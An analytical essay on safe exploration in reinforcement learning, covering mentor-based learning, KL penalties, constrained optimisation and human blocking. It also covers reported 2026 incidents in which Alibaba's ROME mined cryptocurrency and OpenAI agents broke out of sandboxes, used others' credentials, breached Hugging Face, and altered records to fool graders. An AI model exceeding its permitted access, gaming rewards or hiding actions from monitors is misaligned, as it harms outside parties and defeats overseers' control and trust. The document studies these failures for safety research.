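Asymptotic optimality may seem a strange standard, because a trapped learner meets it by doing as well as anyone could from inside the trap. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two unlabelled actions leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. A learner that picks the wrong action still meets the standard. Cohen and colleagues argue that the standard's weakness makes their result more striking,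 since researchers already knew that stronger guarantees lead learners into traps.

Still, the theorem has limited bearing on any particular training run. Developers stop training after a limited number of episodes, and policies trained with policy gradients usually concentrate on a few actions long before trying all the others. A learner can also decide that further exploration isn't worth the lost reward. In one of the paper's examples, an ideal Bayesian learner can take a safe reward of 0.5 at each step or test an action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, though that time may never come. Testing the action at the start is worthwhile, but after a failure at step 100 the learner does better to stop, even though it may be missing much more reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee of both safety and eventual optimality for a learner that starts with no knowledge of what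 is dangerous.

### Exploring through a mentor

To avoid the danger, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their learner, Mentee, either takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs or hands control to the mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

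They tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee surpassed its demonstrator safely in this small test, but this depends on a mentor who recognises every trap. Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief, because the mentor makes only its exploration safe.

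Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The learner can become self-sufficient if the mentor's rule for acting is simple enough to learn and advice given in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones.

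The 2025 paper extends this to learners that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, with no resets and infinitely many possible situations. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall from the mentor's reward after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). This guarantee improves slowly with more steps. With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps.

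These guarantees only bring the learner up to the mentor's level. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy (2019) in which the learner can reach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's learner takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. It surpasses the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions, like the policy that learned to play move C every time. The proof requires finitely many states, and the method can't discover an action that the mentor never takes. For general environments, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a cautious learner can match its mentor, but apart from a toy case, the paper gives only informal arguments that the learner would do better.

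### Does starting from imitation make exploration safer?

Imitation gives a learner some of the knowledge that the theorem about trying everything leaves out. Amodei and colleagues observe that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book, and needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer. Demonstrations can serve the same purpose as the book. A policy cloned from a careful driver starts out driving in the middle of the road, whereas a random policy would soon crash, and the clone's early experiments are mostly small variations on what the driver did. Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy from this starting point.

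But the demonstrations don't show whether the demonstrator avoided a missing action because it is dangerous or simply never needed it. Absence is also weak evidence that an action is rare. If an action does not appear in 1,000 demonstrations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). A clone that took the action at that rate would do so in about 3,800 of 1.28 million episodes.

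Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty may not help much in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a demonstrator would never take a certain action, but the clone was trained on nothing like the current situation and gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the clone of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, so the action is a net gain if it raises the reward by 1. The divergence from the demonstrator would be infinite, so a penalty based on it would rule the action out.

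Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. More demonstrations help only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem may not describe real neural networks, which only approximate such an imitator. But when the researchers fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty, the policy exploited the base model's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

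A competent learner can also do more harm while exploring than one that acts at random. Random actions mostly cancel out or fail, so they seldom achieve anything that takes several correct steps, whether useful or harmful. A learner that presses keys at random on a 50-key keyboard will type a particular ten-character command about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, whereas a language model can type it at the first attempt, even if the command deletes a database. Amodei and colleagues similarly think that methods that follow one exploratory plan over a long period could do more harm than random moves. Competence let the Minecraft clone find its first rewards, and it would also let a learner on a real computer cause serious accidents.

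### Language models that settle too early

A competent learner can also explore too little. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. They used GRPO to train four language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models' instructions gave the grid and the available actions but not the purpose of the task.

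In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square where the learner receives a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A hidden safety score, which is not used in training, includes the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. In Boat Race, the learner should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same square.

| Task and model | Reward that the learner receives | Hidden safety score |
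|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | About 0 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking without this training | 24 | 48 |

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. The models could read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on the shortcut before they found the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Giving the models a longer record of past moves did not help, nor did assigning credit to individual steps. A bonus for more random choices made no difference when it was small and produced incoherent text when it was large.

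The explanation fits what the models did, but the reward itself accounts for much of the result. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's reward was already close to the estimated maximum of 40, so it would have gained little by switching to the safe route even if it had found it. In Boat Race, the much larger model that completed laps received only 24, against 22 for the trained models' back-and-forth stepping, so a learner that had tried both would have gained little by choosing laps. The largest model's runs on these two tasks also stopped before training had settled.

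Island Navigation is a better test of exploration because its reward does measure safety. The learner must reach a goal without stepping into water. It loses a point for each step, and water ends the episode, so a learner that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders about. The models with up to 7 billion parameters misidentified water as the goal and learned to walk into it. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others. In a fourth environment, which tests how the learner handles changed conditions, training succeeded with both of the larger models.

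### Should developers avoid reinforcement learning for capabilities?

Some people conclude that advanced systems should learn by imitation and not by reinforcement learning that makes them more capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from around December 2024, argues that training a model to predict human text does little to push it beyond human ability, doesn't train it in long-term planning, and leaves its reasoning readable. Rewarding results removes these protections, in the post's view, because it favours planning and strategic behaviour and rewards any text that leads to the right answer, even if the text misrepresents how the model got there. The author accepts reinforcement learning that makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable, as well as larger systems built from many calls to an imitation-trained model.

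The concern about reasoning has some experimental support, since Yu and colleagues found that training on outcomes can make a model's answers depend less on its written reasoning. The claim about human ability is weaker, because search made AlphaGo play far better than its imitation-trained network alone. A system that calls an imitation-trained model many times can likewise do much better than the model does in one pass.

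One commenter replied that, at a given level of capability, a weaker model trained to reason in writing is easier to oversee than a stronger one that reasons internally. This is a serious objection if developers will reach that level anyway. The author rejects that premise and says the priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all. They disagree largely about whether anyone can hold capabilities back. Another commenter put the chance of the industry stopping at pure language models at about zero.

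That commenter also distinguished training a model to answer questions correctly from training it to accomplish things in the world. The author agreed that the second is far more dangerous, but expected it to become common. The distinction matters for unsafe exploration because a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that train language models on the results of running code and calling other software, and lists safe exploration during this training as an open problem. With these methods, the safety of a failed attempt depends on whether the training environment keeps the model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

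## What has gone wrong in real training runs?

Language models now train on tasks in which they run code and use other software. At Alibaba and OpenAI, models in training took some actions that got past the limits meant to contain them. Both companies found this in their own records, and most public information about it comes from them.

The best-known incident, the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation. Evaluations test a model without updating its weights, so the breach does not count as unsafe exploration, but it is still useful evidence of what earlier training had taught the model.

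### Alibaba's ROME agent

ROME is an open-source language model that Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other tasks on a computer. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training in a familiar order, with more pretraining followed by imitation of good episodes and then reinforcement learning with a variant of REINFORCE.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training a model. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The firewall's timestamps consistently matched episodes in which the model was running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the violations.

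In the most striking case, the model opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the machine remotely. It also used the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither action was requested or needed for any task.

The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Side effect" is more plausible than "instrumental". An instrumental action serves some goal, but mining coins does not help a program pass its tests, and the team says that the tasks did not require it. REINFORCE makes every action in a successful episode more probable, including useless ones, so a model that fixed a bug and mined coins in the same episode could have been rewarded for both.

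The behaviour may also have arisen without reinforcement learning. If the model already did something like this once in 100,000 episodes after the imitation stage, a million episodes would contain about ten cases without any further learning. The team's account gives no rates and no comparison with a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The matching timestamps are good evidence that the model was responsible, but not that reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. The team could have tested this by giving the model the same tasks and tools before and after the reinforcement learning stage and comparing the number of violations.

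Alibaba responded by writing training tasks that contain security traps, along with example solutions that avoid them. The evidence for the episode comes from the company's own firewall and logs.

### OpenAI's training runs in May 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of each model, called agents, worked on separate tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the training environments were supposed to prevent agents from accessing the internet or communicating with each other, but the agents got around both restrictions.

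OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face breach gives the sequence of events. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, a task OpenAI had not meant to make impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted, unsuccessfully, to break into a shared internal service to get online. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the same service asking other agents for it. The next day, an agent with limited internet access in the same experiment looked for the file on Hugging Face using someone else's access token, which had been exposed online.

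Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet where they were not supposed to, partly by using information from the board.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI reconstructed the events only after the breach. It reports only slight harm from May, but the agents did use outsiders' credentials without permission.

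### What the July breach shows about training

The breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that its products have, to measure the models' full ability. Agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

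On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. According to the complaint, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, and nearly 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team spent two weeks on repairs.

The software developer Simon Willison suspected early on that training was key to what went wrong (Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental*). He thought the breach happened during training. OpenAI's report later contradicted that, but it supports the rest of his suspicion, because the model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

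OpenAI reviewed the training records and found attempts in which agents were rewarded after breaking the rules. One agent had to rewrite a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. The rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as passing data to each other, rose sharply.

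A rising rate is better evidence than Alibaba has for ROME, but it doesn't prove that training caused the rise. The agents were leaving each other information, so later agents could do things that earlier ones could not, and the rate would have risen even if training had taught them nothing.

OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after the outage, which wiped the message board, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board in a different way. They could not have read about the old one, so the tendency to build one must have come from the model. It is less certain that reinforcement learning produced this tendency, since a capable model might come up with the idea without it. OpenAI believes that agents learned to share information from training on authorised teamwork, where sharing helps, and carried this over to settings where they were supposed to work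 alone, and that rewards then strengthened the habit.

The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on the setting. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, it could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

### How an impossible task teaches cheating

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning may explain why this condition matters so much.

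If a training task can't be solved honestly, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO as long as every attempt in a group fails. But if the model cheats in one of 16 attempts and passes the automatic check, the update strongly reinforces that attempt, as it does any rare success. From then on, the model learns to cheat when it trains on that task. OpenAI has not said that it used GRPO, but the same is true of any method that rewards attempts only for passing a check.

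In one of the 15 failures, the model may have correctly reported that the task was impossible. If the check gives zero to everything except a pass, this report scores the same as a cheating attempt that was caught. Training then makes honest reports less likely, and the model loses no reward by trying to cheat instead of admitting failure. If an honest report scored 0.2, cheating would have a higher expected reward only when its chance of success was above 20%.

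OpenAI's remedies fit this explanation. It says it is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task, and that these graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure every problem can be solved in the intended way.

The same pressure was visible in the evaluation. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

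Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had an answer. They had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not include that check. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders by erasing or altering their records. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

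### The pause in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

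OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity, its actions and its written reasoning, using an estimated 20% or so as much computation as the work they monitor. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

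The monitors may miss a model whose written reasoning does not match what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found such mismatches. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. In the July breach, at least, the agents were very open about their plans. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

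OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. These failures occurred in ordinary use, not in training or a formal evaluation. OpenAI also paused access to this model that summer, added tests and monitoring, and then restored access with limits.

### The escape on 20 September

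A month after OpenAI announced the August pause, a model again got out of its training environment. By then, OpenAI had taken its frontier (most advanced) models off the live internet for training and given them a stored copy of part of the web instead. An internal research model was doing an ordinary search task, identifying a person from clues in a blog, and had not been asked to test the network's defences. When its search was blocked, it used a configuration error to get outside the stored web and contacted another organisation's chatbot, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

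Accounts differ on when OpenAI paused training. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), gives 20 September. A Reuters report by Singh gives 2 September, which is wrong and may be a dropped zero. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start on 20 September.

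OpenAI and California also disagree about how long the pause lasted. California's complaint says that OpenAI didn't announce it until 25 September and that it lasted five days. Both sides say training was running again on 1 October, so they seem to disagree mainly about when it stopped. OpenAI counts from the day of the escape, and California from about the day of the announcement.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to look for ways out of the training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from the isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI repaired the faults they had used. It also says that they found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to find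 or one that the monitors would notice.

Training resumed with better containment, monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's safety cases, the arguments it requires before frontier training or evaluation can go ahead, now also cover attempts to break out. Frontier models still train without live internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep it that way until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would have to look like. The September model was already supposed to be offline, so the rule by itself would not have stopped it.

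### How much have outsiders checked?

OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings about the July breach. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a separate report. The July breach is therefore the most thoroughly checked of the incidents, but the logs were so large that the investigators had to use AI models to read them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the models' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be* (2026).

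OpenAI's findings about rising rates during training also depend on automated monitors, which it had tuned with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour. The tuning should help the monitors find more cases, but it does not replace an independent count.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review did not investigate the September escape, and the details of that incident still come from OpenAI.

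There are probably more cases than those made public. In September, OpenAI released six more reports of unexpected behaviour, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges at least 80 losses of control in internal testing, 27 of which OpenAI had made public. No court has yet tested that figure, and it does not show how many of the losses happened in training. The state also says that OpenAI answered its demand for documents with a 14-page letter about matters the company had already disclosed.

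Outside evidence about what has gone wrong in OpenAI's training runs may come from four organisations that signed agreements with the company in November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will have a team of six for four months to test several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

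### Exploration, reward hacking or faulty containment?

| Case | Stage | What the model reached | Could it have earned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Internal network, an outside address, GPUs for mining | Only by accident, as far as the account shows |
| OpenAI, May | Training | The internet, with outsiders' credentials | Yes, if it found the missing material |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | 41 servers and four private repositories | Not there, but similar actions had in training |
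| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | An outside chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot supplied the answer |

Containment failed in all four cases. That explains why the actions had effects outside the training environment, but not why the models tried them.

ROME is the clearest example of unsafe exploration. The model did something harmful that its task did not call for, and a more accurate reward for fixing bugs would not obviously have prevented it. In OpenAI's training runs, exploration and reward hacking are harder to tell apart. The first agent to break out in search of a missing file was exploring. Once such attempts had earned rewards, later ones were at least partly learned, and by July the model was using what it had learned outside training. It is unclear whether the September escape was exploration or learned behavior, because nobody has published how often that model had tried something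 similar before.

"Exploration" also describes these agents less well than it describes a Go program. They understood roughly what they were doing, whereas the usual worry about exploration is that the learner does not know what its actions will do. The agent that copied the hidden library wondered in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, and decided that it only needed to solve the task. In July, an agent recognised that it should not do real harm to outside systems, paused, and then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. The agents that took harmful actions did so while working towards the goal they had been given, not through a rare random choice, so making their choices less random would probably not have stopped them.

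The reported harm from the training runs is much smaller than the harm from the July evaluation, but this is only weak evidence that training is safer. In May, agents in training were already using the internet and other people's credentials, and OpenAI did not stop them until the same model family had broken into another company.

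## What makes exploration safer, and how much improvement does it cost?

After its agents got out of their training environments, OpenAI kept its most capable models off the live internet. This keeps the models from damaging live systems, but also from learning anything they could learn only by using those systems. Other ways of making exploration safer involve a similar trade-off. Developers can move practice into a simulator, cap the average harm, have a person block dangerous actions, keep the policy close to its demonstrator, or train for safety before training for results. The methods that limit harm most firmly also tend to leave the learner the least room for discovery.

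### Practising in a simulator

A simulated crash injures nobody, so a driving program can learn from as many crashes as its developers have the computing power to simulate. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried this at the driverless-car company Waymo in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A policy cloned from such recordings handles ordinary traffic well, but the recordings contain few dangerous moments, and cloning treats a collision as no worse than any other departure from what the human did.

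Their method trains the policy on a weighted sum of expected reward and the log-probability of the human's actions. The reward is very simple. If the nearest vehicle is x metres away, the policy receives

$$\min(x-1,\ 0)$$

so it loses nothing at a distance of a metre or more and loses 0.5 at half a metre. A similar term penalises it for coming within a metre of the road's edge. Nothing in the reward concerns making progress, obeying traffic lights or driving smoothly, so the policy has to get all of that from imitation.

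Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ten-second segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs drove them again. They counted a test segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
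|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The two columns of failures come from different sets of recordings, so failures can only be safely compared within a column. On the hardest scenarios, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method and by 55% compared with plain cloning. Over all scenarios, MGAIL did slightly better than the method with reinforcement learning, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs.

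The lower failure rate came with less progress along the route. Slow driving cannot fully explain the lower failure rate, because the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone covered even less distance and failed more often. In one example, that policy slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large effect on safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

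This is evidence that the policy surpassed the imitation-trained policy, but not that it surpassed the human drivers. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment means about one failure every six minutes, and human drivers clearly fail much less often.

The simulator causes some of those failures because it replays the other road users exactly as they moved in the recording. If the learner brakes where the human did not, the car behind it does not slow down. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each of two policies by cause. In 15 of the 40 failures of the policy trained on both objectives, another vehicle ran into it this way, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Replayed traffic therefore exaggerates the dangers of departing from the recording. It may also hide some, because the policy never meets a driver who reacts to it. The reward has no term for lanes, and another 7 of that policy's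 failures involved straying into the wrong lane or merging badly, which MGAIL never did in the sample.

More realistic simulated traffic would help, but Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) doubt in *Trial without Error* that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. A learner may also exploit errors in a simulator and then do badly in the real world.

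### Limiting the expected harm

If the learner has to practise in the real world, its developers can set a limit on how much harm it may do on average. They define a cost, such as 1 for every time a robot arm enters a space where someone is working, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

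J_C is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the limit.

Suppose that A, B and C are now three ways for a robot to assemble a part, with the same success rates as the three moves (50%, 55% and 80%), and that C also damages the workbench in 10% of attempts. With a limit of d = 0.02, the best policy uses C in 20% of attempts and B in the rest. It succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 80% without a limit and 55% if the robot may never damage anything. The success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points for each percentage point of damage that the developers accept.

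A fixed penalty for damage cannot produce this compromise. If each accident subtracts w from the reward, C is worth 0.80 − 0.10w and B is worth 0.55. The best policy therefore always uses C when w is below 2.5, with accidents in 10% of attempts, and never uses C when w is above 2.5. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to policies that violated the safety constraint heavily, and a penalty of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward.

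An older solution is to adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This usually produces a final policy that respects the limit, but safe exploration depends on the policies used during training, which may exceed it.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep every policy in the sequence within the limit. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new one that solves

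$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here A is the advantage from the performance difference lemma, and A_C is the same quantity for costs. A cost t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now. The averages are over states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take there. As with conservative policy iteration, these estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the last condition keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy below δ.

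Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, this comes to 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so in this example the theorem guarantees nothing. To bring the possible excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and the learner would hardly move. Achiam and colleagues do describe a version of the update that is certain to respect the limit, provided that the first policy does. They replaced it with CPO because its steps would be too small in practice.

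The practical algorithm therefore uses approximations, with some protection against their errors. If an update still breaks the limit and no ordinary update would fix this, the next update only reduces the cost, regardless of the reward. In most of the tests, the cost also included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept unsafe behaviour close to the permitted limit throughout training, while an algorithm trained without the limit exceeded it in every task. The method with an adjustable penalty sometimes went over the limit and sometimes stayed further below it than necessary. With the four-legged robot, this method stayed roughly within the limit at first because the robot moved too poorly to do much that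 was unsafe. When the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, unsafe behaviour rose sharply.

A limit on average cost works best for frequent, minor harm. The learner estimates the cost from its own episodes, so the estimate leaves out any rare disaster that didn't occur in them. The limit also doesn't push harm below d. In the simpler tasks, CPO brought the cost almost exactly up to the limit, because allowing a higher cost earned more reward.

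### Letting a person block dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues had a person supervise a learner in three Atari games, much as a driving instructor supervises a student. For the first four and a half hours, the person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the rest of training at full speed.

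| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not noticeably slow its learning. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped other learners, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

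Blocking can fail, as it did in the game Road Runner. Learners there tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where they score more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the learner began to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that unusual position. Because a death that got past the Blocker earned reward, reinforcement learning had in effect searched for the Blocker's mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

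They also tested whether a large penalty would be enough once a person had blocked the early catastrophes, and found that it was not. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 0.3. The learner seems to forget, because once it avoids a mistake it gets no more examples of it, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. It attempted a catastrophe about 0.012 times per episode while it was still learning and 0.003 times once the researchers froze its weights. Making it always choose its most probable action brought the rate to zero with frozen weights, but raised it to 0.079 while the learner was still training. A blocker therefore has to stay in place throughout training.

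The main cost of this method is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of attempts that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. That was possible only because the untrained learner kept trying to do the forbidden thing. A learner that already behaved well might try it once in 100,000 observations, and the person would then have to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Starting from imitation makes each hour of exploration safer, but it makes a reliable blocker much more expensive to train.

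The method also works only if a person can recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the learner could avoid at the last moment. In other cases, the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames before the catastrophe, and an overseer would have to understand the task well to spot it.

Robots move slowly enough for a person to take over, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how several systems use such takeovers differently in training. HG-DAgger, a successor to DAgger, lets the supervisor decide when to take control. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system, stores the human's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so the policy can imitate a correction and also learn from its result. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The supervisor then only needs to notice when something is going wrong, not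 to be good at the task, so the robot can learn to do it better than the supervisor could. But because the policy learns to avoid interventions, it learns to avoid only the dangers the supervisor notices.

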